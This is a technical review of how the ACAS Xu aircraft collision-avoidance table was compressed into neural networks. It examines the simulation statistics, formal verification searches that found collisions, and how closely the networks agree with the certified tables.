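Julian and colleagues pruned the ACAS Xu network in small steps. In each step they removed the 2% of connections with weights closest to zero, which should matter least, and retrained the network so the remaining connections could compensate. With 40% of the connections gone, the advisories had changed only slightly. At 60%, the typical score error and the policy error had both doubled, and at 80% the advisories had changed drastically. The errors were scattered across the whole table because a weight in an early layer can affect the scores of every state.

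Removing 60% of the connections leaves 40% of the multiplications, so the network would run at most 2.5 times faster and would still be at least 20 times slower than the table. Even removing 90%, which worked for images, would have left it at least five times slower. The actual speedup would be smaller because the program also has to keep track of which connections remain.

### Splitting the table by vertical timing and previous advisory

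A network can be smaller if it has less to learn. Julian and colleagues divided the table by two of its seven state variables: τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Nine values of τ and five previous advisories give 45 combinations, and they trained a separate network for each. If the previous advisory was a strong right turn and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 5 seconds, the system runs only the network for that combination. Bak and Tran point out that when the two aircraft stay at the same altitude, τ is always zero and the system needs only five of the networks.

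Each network takes the five remaining variables as inputs and has six hidden layers of 45 units, or about 11,000 parameters. It has to reproduce the table's values for about 2.7 million states instead of 120 million. Each calculation takes about one fifty-fifth as many multiplications as it did with the single network. If computing time fell in proportion, the 500 calculations that took the single network 0.3 seconds would take about 5 milliseconds. All 45 networks together still occupy about 2 MB. Each network trained in about two hours, and several could train at once, so a complete set took one day instead of four.

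The array produced advisories in 3% less time than the table, and the researchers dropped pruning.

The disadvantage of splitting the table is that the networks cannot share what they learn. A single network can use the similarity between the scores at τ = 10 and τ = 20 seconds, but two separate networks must each learn their own set from scratch. Splitting by previous advisory is fairly natural, since there is nothing between "weak left" and "strong left" to interpolate, but time is continuous. When τ lies between two of the nine values, the system has to choose one of the networks, presumably the nearest, as the table does. The array's scores therefore change gradually with the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, but in steps with τ.

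Later work suggests that τ may not have been the best variable to split by. Boniol and colleagues converted a larger version of the ACAS Xu table into a diagram of yes-or-no questions about the state. Their software arranged the questions to keep the diagram small and put those about τ last. They concluded that τ influences the advisory less than the other variables do. Any split into 45 equal parts would have saved about as much time, and a different one might have given each network an easier task.

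They also timed the networks on newer computers. On a desktop, one network calculation took 1.6 microseconds on average and one table lookup took 123 microseconds. The networks' advantage here is much larger than 3%, probably in part because the tests used random states, so each lookup fetched data from a different part of a very large table. On four small embedded boards, which could not hold the table, the networks averaged between 72 and 514 microseconds. At the slowest of these speeds, 500 calculations would take about a quarter of a second. The timings are only a rough guide, because the shortest one for the desktop is 9 nanoseconds, far too short for the 13,000 or so multiplications that each network needs.

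### A different table and different encounters

Unlike the single network, the 45 small ones copied the updated table, whose scores Julian and colleagues had changed to reduce split advisories. The researchers also added the probability of a split advisory, P(Split), to the measures they wanted to keep low. They simulated 10 million new encounters, with varied geometries and sensor noise, instead of the earlier 1.5 million.

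The results therefore cannot be compared with those of the earlier test. The original table alerted in 55% of its encounters and reversed an advisory in 0.7%. The updated table alerted in 67% of the new encounters and reversed in 2.7%, almost four times as often. The new scores, the new encounters or both could have caused these increases, and Julian and colleagues published no run of the original table on the new set. They also gave no P(Split) for the original table, so readers cannot tell how much the update helped. The only fair comparison for each array is with the updated table in the same test:

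| System | P(NMAC) | P(Alert) | P(Reversal) | P(Split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 0.0001472 | 0.6705 | 0.0270 | 0.0969 |
| First array | 0.0001846 | 0.5668 | 0.0475 | 0.0701 |
| Array with the Clear of Conflict penalty moved outside | 0.0001564 | 0.6098 | 0.0435 | 0.0754 |
| Array also trained with online costs (final array) | 0.0001451 | 0.6513 | 0.0314 | 0.0801 |

The first array was clearly less safe than the updated table on this set of encounters. If every encounter counts equally, the array had 1,846 NMACs and the table had 1,472, a difference of 374, or 25%. If the two systems had flown separate samples, the standard error of that difference would be √(1,472 + 1,846), or about 58, so the difference would be more than six standard errors. They probably flew the same encounters, which makes the evidence at least as strong.

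It also alerted in 15% fewer encounters and had 28% fewer split advisories, but 76% more reversals. Some of the missing alerts were probably needed, although fewer alerts are normally better.

These figures do not show how much safety was lost by splitting one large network into 45 small ones, because the updated table may also have been harder to copy. To measure the effect of splitting, the researchers would have had to train a large network on the updated table and test it in the same 10 million encounters, but they reported no such test.

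### Moving a penalty out of the network

Julian and colleagues compared the first array's scores with the table's and found large errors in the score for Clear of Conflict. The errors came from a penalty for ending an alert too early, which applies when the previous advisory was a turn and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other if both continued straight.

The passing distance follows from the state variables. Let x and y be the intruder's position ahead of the ownship and to its left, and let u and w be the intruder's velocity relative to the ownship in the same directions. The time t to closest approach and the distance d at that moment are

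t = −(x × u + y × w) ÷ (u² + w²)

d = √((x + t × u)² + (y + t × w)²)

If the ownship flies at 400 ft per second and the intruder crosses from right to left at 300 ft per second, then u is −400 and w is 300. If the intruder is 20,000 ft ahead and 12,000 ft to the right, the aircraft will pass 2,400 ft apart in about 46 seconds, and the penalty applies. With the intruder still 20,000 ft ahead, the penalty also applies at 10,100 ft to the right, where the passing distance is 3,920 ft, but not at 9,900 ft, where it is 4,080 ft.

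Far from the intruder, the Clear of Conflict score is about 0 without the penalty and −15 or lower with it. A shift of 200 ft in the intruder's position can therefore change the score by 15 points or more. Most penalties in the table spread to neighbouring states during the optimisation and produce gradual slopes. This one does not, because once the system gives Clear of Conflict, the previous advisory is no longer a turn and the penalty cannot apply again in the next second.

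A neural network of this kind calculates a continuous function, so it can only approximate a sudden jump by using a very steep slope. The slope takes up many of its units, and a small network has few to spare. Changing the weights to fit the jump also disturbs the scores in other states.

The first repair was to subtract the penalty from the table before training, so the network learns the smoother scores that remain. In flight, the program computes d with the formula above and, if the penalty applies, adds it back to the network's Clear of Conflict score. This puts the jump exactly where it should be. The network's scores also became more accurate at close range, where the jump had not been the main problem.

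With this change, NMACs fell from 1,846 to 1,564, or by nearly five standard errors, but were still 6% above the table's 1,472. That difference of 92 would be only 1.7 standard errors with separate samples. With shared encounters, it would be significant if at least about 420 NMACs occurred with both systems, which seems likely. The number of reversals hardly fell and remained 61% above the table's.

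### Training with the online costs

The researchers had expected fewer reversals because the repaired array's advisories matched the table's well when plotted. The online costs, which are adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the scores in flight, explained the discrepancy. After a strong-turn advisory, one of these adjustments lowers the scores of Clear of Conflict and the weak turns so that the system does not end the strong turn too soon.

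These adjustments had less effect on the networks than on the table, because training with the asymmetric loss had made the networks exaggerate the best advisory's lead over the others. An online cost large enough to change the table's choice could be too small to change the network's.

In an invented example, the previous advisory was strong left and the online cost lowers the score of weak left by 2 points:

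| | Weak left, before and after the cost | Strong left | Chosen advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | −4.0, then −6.0 | −5.0 | Strong left |
| Network with the original training | −3.2, then −5.2 | −5.8 | Weak left |
| Network trained with online costs | −4.8, then −6.8 | −4.2 | Strong left |

Each network score is wrong by 0.8 points. The original training treats weak left as the best advisory because it has the higher score before the online cost. The errors therefore raise weak left's score and lower strong left's, so the online cost of 2 points no longer changes their order.

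For the second repair, Julian and colleagues applied the online costs to the table before identifying the best advisory. The loss then treated that advisory as the best, but the network's target scores stayed the same. In the example, strong left now counts as the best, so the errors favour the advisory that the complete system should give.

NMACs fell again, from 1,564 to 1,451, and reversals fell by 28%. The drop in NMACs is about two standard errors with separate samples, so it is less certain than the drop from the first repair. Online costs let designers adjust the system without computing a new table, but these networks are fitted to one set of costs, so designers might have to retrain them after a substantial change.

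### Does the final array match the table?

Julian and colleagues write that the final array "outperforms the table in all metrics except P(Reversal)", which they report increased slightly. The NMAC counts do not support this claim. The final array had 1,451 NMACs and the table had 1,472, a difference of 1.4%. If the two counts came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be √(1,472 + 1,451), or about 54, so a difference of 21 could easily be chance.

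Testing both systems on the same encounters could make such a small difference statistically significant only if they had NMACs in almost exactly the same ones. Let b be the number of encounters in which only the table had an NMAC, and c the number in which only the array did. Then b − c is 21, and b + c would have to be below about 115. The two systems would therefore have at least 1,400 NMACs in common, about 95% of the total. That seems unlikely, since one system alerted in 192,000 more encounters than the other, but the paper does not give b and c, so readers cannot check.

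The result is better evidence that the final array is about as safe as the table than that it is safer. If the samples were separate, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 8% fewer NMACs to about 6% more, so a large loss of safety on this set of encounters is unlikely. Julian and colleagues conclude that the compressed versions perform as well as the table, which describes the NMAC result more accurately than "outperforms" does. Confirming a 1.4% difference would take roughly 260 million separate encounters for each system, and a difference that small would hardly matter to anyone choosing between them.

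These calculations assume that all encounters have equal weight. Julian and colleagues weighted encounters in the 2016 test but do not report whether they did so again. Even if each NMAC had a weight of 0.05, the final array's advantage would be only 1.7 standard errors, which is inconclusive. With a weight of 10, the first array's 25% increase would be only two standard errors, so the evidence against that array could be weaker than it looks.

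The test also gives evidence on whether smoother scores make a network safer than its table. In the earlier test, the single network had 18% fewer NMACs than the table it copied. The same advantage here would have meant about 260 fewer NMACs, far more than the difference of 21. The scores of all three arrays change gradually with the aircraft's positions, yet the first array had many more NMACs than the table. As the repairs made the networks copy the table more accurately, the number fell to about the table's level but not clearly below it. This suggests that copying errors affected NMACs more than smoothing did.

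### Fewer split advisories, more reversals

The differences in the other three measures are far too large to be due to chance. Over 10 million equally weighted encounters, the final array alerted in 192,000 fewer encounters than the table did. It gave split advisories in 168,000 fewer (17% less) and reversed its advisories in 44,000 more (16% more). If the two had been run on separate samples, the standard error of the difference in reversals would be under 800.

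The networks had a lower proportion of split advisories than the table even before the repairs. Of the encounters with an alert, about 14.5% had a split advisory with the table and about 12.3% with each of the three arrays, assuming that P(Split), like P(Alert), is a share of all encounters. Both repairs concerned scores that should stop alerts from ending too early, but neither reduced the networks' proportion. Smoothing may explain the networks' advantage here, even if it did little for NMACs, because scores that change gradually may be less likely to switch an alert off for a moment and on again.

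A 16% increase in reversals may not be "slight", because reversals were a major concern in the development of ACAS Xa. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the first version of the logic in the tuning effort had nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, and reversals fell to about a third of the number with TCAS.

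The team required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. If the networks had to do at least as well as the table on every measure, the final array would fail on reversals.

Pilots' distrust of reversals matters less for a drone that follows its advisories automatically, but a reversed turn also wastes time. A drone that has turned left at 3° per second for five seconds must turn right for another five seconds to return to its original heading. The published totals do not separate necessary reversals, such as those after an intruder turns towards the ownship, from those that a better first advisory would have avoided. But both systems faced the same kind of traffic, so intruders that turn unexpectedly probably do not explain the difference.

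Julian and colleagues also simulated ten aircraft at once, all using the networks, with random starting positions and speeds. Each aircraft calculated the scores for every intruder separately and then combined them into one advisory. Over 80 seconds, no two aircraft came closer than 5,564 ft, although a few reversed their turns as different intruders became more urgent. They report only one such scenario and do not compare the result with the table's, so the simulation shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

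### Repairs chosen after seeing the results

The researchers made both repairs because of poor simulation results. They say the first array's results in the 10-million-encounter test made more work necessary, and they made the second repair because reversals remained after the first. They then evaluated the final array on what appears to be the same set of encounters, and they do not mention any new ones.

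This is less serious because the networks trained only on the table's states and scores, not on the encounters, so they could not memorise particular flights. Both repairs also have a clear mechanical reason that does not depend on the encounter set, so they would probably help on a new set. The bias is therefore unlikely to account for much of the fall from 1,846 NMACs to 1,451.

Selecting the best of several trained versions could easily account for the final array's advantage of 21 NMACs over the table. A count of about 1,450 has a standard deviation of around 38. If the researchers had trained five equally safe versions and tested them independently, the lowest count would on average be about 44 below the true value, more than twice that advantage. The effect would be smaller if the versions were tested on the same encounters, because they would often fail in the same ones. The paper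 does not report how many versions the researchers trained. Stopping work once the results look good has a similar effect, because a lucky result is more likely to be the last one.

The table may also have had an advantage. Julian and colleagues changed its scores after finding too many split advisories. If they found these in the test encounters, the updated table was adjusted to the test, and the direction of the overall bias is uncertain.

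The standard errors do not include variation from training. Each network starts from random parameters, so a second array trained the same way would give slightly different advisories and a different number of NMACs. One result suggests that this variation could be large. Every encounter begins without an advisory, so the nine networks for a previous advisory of Clear of Conflict determine whether the first alert occurs. The penalty in the first repair never applied to those nine, and their training data should have stayed the same, yet the share of encounters with an alert rose from 57% to 61%. Retraining alone may have caused the rise, or the researchers may have changed something else that they did not report. Training several arrays and simulating encounters with each would show how much the results depend on the starting parameters.

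A fresh set of encounters would have removed most of the doubt about selection, and generating one from an encounter model requires only more computing time. New encounters from the same model would still have the same weaknesses as the old ones, and the ACAS Xa team also checked safety with a separate European model. Holland and colleagues simulated TCAS and ACAS X in identical encounters and reported induced and unresolved NMACs separately. The published results for the networks, like those of the earlier test, do not separate the two, so readers cannot tell how many of the final array's 1,451 NMACs its own advisories caused.

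It is also unclear whether the networks in this test are the ones that other researchers later examined. Julian and colleagues describe hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 parameters per network, and these figures are consistent with each other. *Reluplex* (2017), a paper on proving properties of neural networks, describes 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 hidden units each, or 50 per layer, which gives about 13,300 parameters. Bak and Tran also describe layers of 50 units, and they call the system an early prototype. *Reluplex* reports an error in one network that simulations had also revealed and that the developers planned to fix by retraining, so the networks were still being developed. The result of 1,451 NMACs may therefore not apply to the public networks, which researchers later searched for collisions.

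## Formal searches for collisions that simulation could miss

A simulation covers a finite number of encounters, so it cannot guarantee that a network will act correctly in every possible one. Ten million simulated encounters can easily miss a failure that occurs once in 100 million. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) acknowledge this limit in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, which examines the kind of network they had helped to develop.

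Formal verification aims for a proof that covers every state in a given range. Researchers first applied it to single advisories of the ACAS Xu networks and later to whole flights.

### Proofs about a single advisory

Each hidden unit in these networks outputs its weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative. If we fix which units output zero, the scores are a linear function of the inputs, and standard software can check any linear condition on them. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try.

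The program in *Reluplex* delays that choice. It starts from trial values that may break the rule for some units and repairs those units one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one for each behaviour of a unit, only after it has repaired that unit five times. In the published tests it never needed more than about 70 nested splits, so it could ignore most of the 300 units. The user states a property, and the program searches for an input that violates it. If the search ends without finding one, none exists, apart from possible rounding errors in the arithmetic.

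Under property 3, one of the ten in the paper, the network must never give Clear of Conflict when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. The program proved this for all 42 networks it checked, in just under eight hours of computing. Under property 8, when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the network should either repeat weak left or give Clear of Conflict. This property failed because the program found an input for which the network did neither and disagreed with the table.

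A proof of property 3 does little to show whether the aircraft will collide, because the property covers one output at one moment, while safety depends on how a series of advisories moves the aircraft. A network that issued strong left and strong right in alternate seconds would satisfy the property, but the ownship would fly almost straight into the intruder. A network that always turned the ownship the wrong way would also satisfy it.

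Most work on these networks has nevertheless checked only single outputs, partly because the networks became a standard test for verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still includes all 45 networks and all ten properties from 2017, which make 186 problems. Verification has become much faster. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, while the competition gives each program 116 seconds per problem.

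### From one advisory to a whole flight

Checking single outputs can prove that whole flights are safe if the property being checked is strong enough. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, call an advisory "safeable" if the aircraft can follow it for one second and then still escape with the strongest available climb or descent. If a system gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an intruder that starts in a safeable position can never cause an NMAC.

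They tested this on networks for VerticalCAS, a simplified public system modelled on an early version of ACAS Xa. Of 42,032 queries, 3,957 (9.4%) produced a counterexample. Many of these lay on the boundary between climb and descend advisories, where the unsafe regions for the two meet at a single point. To pass, a network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point, which no approximation can be expected to do. Each counterexample is a single advisory that might lead to a collision under worst-case assumptions, so the 9.4% is a poor measure of risk.

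Julian and Kochenderfer instead tracked the states an encounter could reach over time, using VerticalCAS and its counterpart for turns, HorizontalCAS. They divided the possible states into small cells and used a verification program to list every advisory the network could give anywhere in each cell. They then calculated the region the aircraft could reach one second later under each of those advisories and marked every cell that region touched. Starting from all states at the edge of the system's range, they repeated this step until the marked cells either included an NMAC or stopped changing.

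The formal search needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time, even though the HorizontalCAS networks were smaller than those for ACAS Xu and both aircraft flew at fixed speeds. The ownship flew at 200 ft per second (118 knots) and the intruder at 185 ft per second (110 knots).

| System | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | Straight intruder, exact turns | Safe, at least 1,046 ft apart |
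| HorizontalCAS | Turn rates slightly inexact | No proof |
| HorizontalCAS, retrained to alert more | Turn rates off by up to 0.2° per second | Safe |
| HorizontalCAS | Position errors of up to 5% | No proof |
| HorizontalCAS | Intruder as fast as the ownship | No proof |
| VerticalCAS | Level intruder, accelerations off by up to 5 ft/s² | Safe |
| VerticalCAS | Pilot delays of up to three seconds | No proof |
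| VerticalCAS, second reversals blocked | Pilot delays of up to three seconds | Safe |

The horizontal proof is fragile. An intruder turning at 0.2° per second changes its heading by only 12° in a minute, and an ordinary turn is about fifteen times as fast. Two of the failures also involve reversals. With position errors, many cells allow both strong left and strong right, so the network could in principle keep reversing until the aircraft met. The vertical networks could do the same with a slow pilot, but a rule against second reversals solved that problem. These failures make it seem more serious that the final array in the 2018 simulations reversed its advisories 16% more often than the table.

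The method can prove that a system is safe but not that it is unsafe. It assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it, so it also includes flights in its analysis that could never occur. A "no proof" result therefore does not mean that a collision can happen.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the public ACAS Xu networks themselves were safe, at all the speeds and distances they were trained for. They made assumptions that favour the networks:

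- The sensors are perfect.
- The ownship obeys each advisory at once and turns at exactly the ordered rate.
- After Clear of Conflict, the ownship flies straight.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed.
- The intruder never turns.

A real system has to cope with much worse, so it should at least be safe under these conditions.

Their method starts from the NMACs and works back in time. It rounds the aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds to a grid before each network calculation, much as Jia and Rinard had proposed for single outputs. The computer can then run the network on every possible input instead of analyzing its units.

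The first grid had steps of 500 ft for position, 100 ft per second for speed and 1.5° for heading. It divided the NMAC states into 4 position squares, 11 bands for the ownship's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for heading. Combined with five possible previous advisories and two vertical cases, one with both aircraft at the same altitude and one with the altitude gap closing, this gave 1,267,200 groups of states.

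For each group, the program calculates exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It runs the network on those earlier states and keeps the ones in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the NMAC. It repeats this second by second until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range. If states remain at that distance, the program has found a complete flight from first detection to NMAC. Bak and Tran then replay that flight without rounding. If the NMAC disappears, they make the grid finer and search again.

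On a server with 128 virtual processors, the program usually found an NMAC in less than a minute, and the NMACs also occurred without rounding. So the networks can fail even when nothing else goes wrong, which the noisy simulations of 2016 could not show.

The same method can prove safety in narrower conditions. With the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft per second, Bak and Tran checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to an NMAC. This result has little practical use, because 1,000 ft per second is 592 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise. With the fixed speeds from the HorizontalCAS study, the proof took 61 seconds. Both proofs apply to the networks with rounded inputs, not the original ones. They also check the distance only once a second, and two fast aircraft can cross the 1,000 ft width of the NMAC zone between checks.

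### A turn into the intruder's path

In one of the encounters that Bak and Tran found, the system causes the collision. The ownship is flying at 68 knots. An intruder at the same altitude approaches from behind and to the left at 652 knots, on a course that will cross the ownship's track. The two aircraft start just over 10 nautical miles apart.

If neither aircraft turned, the intruder would cross behind the ownship and pass it on the right, 4,260 ft away at the closest point. But when the distance has fallen to 54,540 ft, the network outputs a weak right turn. It continues to output right turns, some of them strong, for the next 54 seconds. By then the ownship has turned 88° and moved about 3,700 ft to the right. That puts it 254 ft from the intruder, which a risk study would class as an induced NMAC.

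Bak and Tran print the starting states of four such encounters. From these one can calculate how closely the aircraft would have passed if both had flown straight, using the formula for passing distance from the 2018 repair:

| Encounter | Ownship | Intruder | Closest distance if both fly straight | Final distance with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn into the intruder's path | 68 knots | 652 knots | 4,260 ft | 254 ft |
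| Turn at the edge of the range | 83 knots | 660 knots | 490 ft | 309 ft |
| Slow intruder | 66 knots | 231 knots | 75 ft | Under 500 ft |
| Fast ownship | 571 knots | 710 knots | 4,740 ft | 499 ft |

The calculation suggests that the advisories also caused the NMAC in the fast ownship encounter, although Bak and Tran do not mention this. The aircraft start at different altitudes and take 75 seconds to reach the same one. On straight courses, they would have passed each other after 39 seconds and been 9 nautical miles apart when they reached the same altitude. Instead, the network turned the ownship until it was flying in nearly the same direction as the intruder, and the aircraft stayed close together until their altitudes matched.

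In the second encounter, the network ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the NMAC still happened. The choice of turn seems to be the cause. The network ordered a weak right turn and held it for most of the 56 seconds available, whereas a strong left turn through 90° would have kept the ownship more than 4,000 ft from the intruder's path. Bak and Tran instead suggest extending the range so that the turn can begin earlier.

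Bak and Tran consider the way the network receives the intruder's direction the likely cause of the NMAC in the slow intruder encounter. The direction is given as an angle from −180° to 180°. Both extremes mean "directly behind", but the network receives them as opposite ends of a scale. After 142 seconds, the angle jumps from one extreme to the other, and the advisory immediately changes from weak left to strong right.

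### Would an encounter model produce these flights?

The table and the networks' training cover ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft per second (59 to 711 knots), intruder speeds up to 1,200 ft per second and distances up to 60,760 ft. All four encounters lie within these limits, except that they begin slightly beyond the maximum distance so that the system can respond as soon as the intruder comes into range.

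The encounter with the turn into the intruder's path would nevertheless be very rare in a simulation based on real traffic. Its intruder flies at 1,100 ft per second, close to the speed of sound at sea level. Few aircraft in the radar data would have flown that fast, and even fewer at the altitude of a 68-knot drone. The first turn came 54 seconds before the NMAC, but the radar-based model described earlier normally starts an encounter 40 seconds before closest approach, so a normal run would begin too late to include the advisory that led to the NMAC. Importance sampling could make the encounter rarer still, because a scheme that favours small miss distances seldom draws aircraft that would pass 4,260 ft apart.

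The slow intruder encounter is harder to dismiss. A drone at 66 knots and an aircraft at 231 knots are ordinary traffic, and they are on a collision course from the start. The network has more than two minutes to separate them and fails. The encounter is unusual in its length, 159 seconds, during which the intruder flies perfectly straight and both aircraft stay at the same altitude.

Bak and Tran measured how often random simulation finds such failures. They drew starting states evenly from the whole range of speeds and directions, rather than from a traffic model, and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million flights for each of the two vertical cases. A batch contained 17 NMACs on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude. When the altitude gap was closing, the average was 0.07, or about one NMAC in every 14 batches.

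The same figures show that the networks usually perform well. If both aircraft fly straight from a starting distance of about 62,000 ft, roughly 0.26% of random directions lead to a pass within 500 ft, or nearly 3,900 flights per batch. Checks once a second would miss some of these passes. If only 17 NMACs remain, the networks prevent more than 99% of those that would otherwise occur, at least with perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns.

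Failures with slower intruders are far rarer. In the 150 million flights at equal altitude, no NMAC involved an intruder slower than 928 ft per second (550 knots). About 116 million of the flights had intruders below that speed, so the failure rate among them is probably under one in 38 million. The backward search found a failure with an intruder flying at 390 ft per second because the search does not depend on chance.

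A system can therefore have a low simulated NMAC rate and still have real counterexamples. The simulated rate weights each flight by how often it occurs in the model, while a formal search weights all flights equally. A failure that occurs in one encounter in ten million would have a 37% chance of never appearing in a test of ten million encounters. One occurrence would raise the final array's count from 1,451 NMACs to 1,452.

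If a drone operated near a training area for fast jets, encounters like the first one would become more common, and the rate simulated from ordinary traffic would no longer apply. The counterexamples would still be valid, but they would not show how much the risk had grown.

### Putting a probability on a violated property

Some verification methods do use probabilities. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, calculate upper and lower limits on the probability that a network satisfies a property when its inputs are random. Their program divides the input space into boxes and tries to prove that the property always holds or always fails in each one. It adds up the probabilities of the boxes in each of these two groups and splits the undecided boxes, starting with the most probable.

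Li and colleagues tested nine of the ACAS Xu networks on property 2, which concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the ownship. *Reluplex* defines the property as requiring that Clear of Conflict never have the worst score of the five advisories. Li and colleagues say instead that it must never have the best score, but their results fit the original definition better, since Clear of Conflict should usually be the best choice when a slow intruder is far away. For the network that applies after a weak right turn at equal altitude, the probability of satisfying the property is between 92.3% and 97.2%.

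These percentages are not collision risks. Li and colleagues use normal distributions for the random inputs and treat them as independent to keep the method simple. An encounter model takes its probabilities from recorded traffic and preserves the links between variables. It also produces whole flights, while this method examines one output at one moment. Even a violation of property 2 may be harmless. The 2017 study found violations in 35 of 36 networks and accepted them because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

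The limits are also too wide to be useful for rare events. The gap between the upper and lower limits ranges from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points across the nine networks. Even the narrowest gap is about 100 times the final array's simulated NMAC probability of 0.0145%. Bounding the NMAC probability itself would require the encounter model's distribution, much narrower limits and a way to follow each box through a minute or more of advisories.

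### Would the table fail in the same encounters?

Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results do not show whether compression caused the failures. The table itself had 1,472 NMACs in the 10-million-encounter test, and its optimisation allows some risk in order to reduce alerts. As Julian and Kochenderfer point out, a formal search checks whether an NMAC is possible at all, however improbable, and the optimisation does not guarantee that it is impossible.

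Of the four encounters, the slow intruder encounter is the most likely to reveal a fault that only the networks have. The table's entries for −180° and 180° describe the same situation, so the optimisation should give them the same scores, and the table's advisory should not change as the intruder passes directly behind. In the other three, the network orders a long turn in a poor direction or at a poor rate. That choice may come from the table or from an error in the network's scores. Only running the table from the same starting states could settle this.

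The failures may not apply to the networks from the 2018 simulations either, because they seem to be a different set, with 45 units per hidden layer instead of 50. But the 2018 networks take the direction to the intruder in the same form, so they could have the same weakness when the intruder is directly behind.

Bak and Tran also tested the networks without the rest of ACAS Xu, such as its online costs and vertical advisories. In three of the four encounters the aircraft were at the same altitude, and a modest climb might have prevented the NMAC. The results show that the public networks are unsafe on their own, but not that ACAS Xu would be unsafe with them.

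Anyone with access to the ACAS Xu table could run the same search on it. The method rounds a network's inputs so that the network behaves like a large lookup table, and the ACAS Xu table is already a lookup table.

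## State-by-state comparison with the table, and exact alternatives

Unlike Bak and Tran, Boniol and colleagues had the ACAS Xu tables as well as the networks. In 2026 they ran networks on states taken from the tables and counted how often the networks' advisories matched the tables'.

### Agreement in five public networks

The 45 public networks form five groups of nine, one group for each previous advisory. Boniol and colleagues tested the first network in each group. They separated the states where the table gives Clear of Conflict from those where it gives a turn advisory.

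| Network | Agreement where the table gives Clear of Conflict | Agreement where the table orders a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

The networks reproduce Clear of Conflict advisories well but turn advisories badly. Network 1 does worst on turns. It presumably applies when the previous advisory is Clear of Conflict, so it would determine when the first alert begins.

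The single large network of 2018 had a policy error of 2.02% across all states, but the table advises Clear of Conflict in most of them. Network 1 would have a policy error of about 6% if a tenth of the states called for turns, and about 16% if a third did. Comparing turns alone is fairer, and the gap is still wide, because the 2018 network reproduced 90–94% of the table's turn advisories.

Part of the gap may come from the size of the networks. Julian and colleagues published a policy error for the large network but none for the 45 small ones, so nobody outside the project knows how closely the small networks matched their own table. The 2026 percentages also count every mismatch equally, so a strong left turn in place of a weak left turn counts as much as a right turn in place of a left one. The published results do not separate these two kinds of mismatch.

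### Which table did the networks learn?

A larger part of the gap may come from the table, because the 2026 grid cannot be the same as the one Julian and colleagues used. The 2026 tables have 10 values of τ (the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation), 12 speeds for each aircraft, 41 distances and 39 values for each of the two angles. That makes 89.8 million states for each previous advisory, or 449 million in all, compared with 120 million in the table that Julian and colleagues compressed. Each of their small networks learned about 2.7 million states, while the 2026 tables have 9 million for each combination of τ and previous advisory.

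The dates also suggest that the 45 public networks were trained on a different table from the ones Boniol and colleagues used. *Reluplex* described the networks in February 2017. Boniol and colleagues call their tables certified and cite the ACAS Xu standard of December 2020. The developers had already changed the table's scores once, to reduce split advisories, and they had almost four years between those dates to change them again. Bak and Tran also call the public networks an early prototype.

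These results do not prove that the networks learned a different policy, because Boniol and colleagues do not report which table the networks were trained on. If the newer table were the old one with more grid points, a good network would match it almost as well at the new points, except near the borders between advisories, so a drop from over 90% to 57–70% on turns would be surprising. If the optimisation had changed, the networks could be accurate copies of the older table's policy and still disagree with the newer table.

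Two other explanations are possible. Boniol and colleagues do not specify whether they tested each network only on states with its own value of τ. The first network in each group is for τ = 0. If the test included all ten values, nine tenths of the states would be ones the network never handles in flight. It would order turns in many states where a large τ makes them unnecessary, which should also lower its agreement on Clear of Conflict. That agreement is mostly above 96%, so this explanation seems less likely.

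The test might also have left out the Clear of Conflict penalty, which the 2018 repair moved from the networks to a separate formula. Without it, the networks would give Clear of Conflict too often. But this would not explain why the network for a previous advisory of Clear of Conflict did worst on turns, because the penalty never applies in that case.

Training the same kind of network on the 2020 table would settle the question, as would testing the public networks on the table they were trained on. Until then, the 2026 figures show that the public networks are poor substitutes for the current table, but not that small networks cannot copy it.

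### Why agreement per state does not measure risk

An agreement rate weights every state in the grid equally, but the harm from an error in flight depends on how often encounters reach that state and on what the system does next.

Here is an invented comparison of two networks:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| States with the wrong advisory | 10% | 1% |
| Encounters that reach one of these states | 20% | 2% |
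| Chance that the error then causes an NMAC | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Extra NMACs per million encounters | 2 | 100 |

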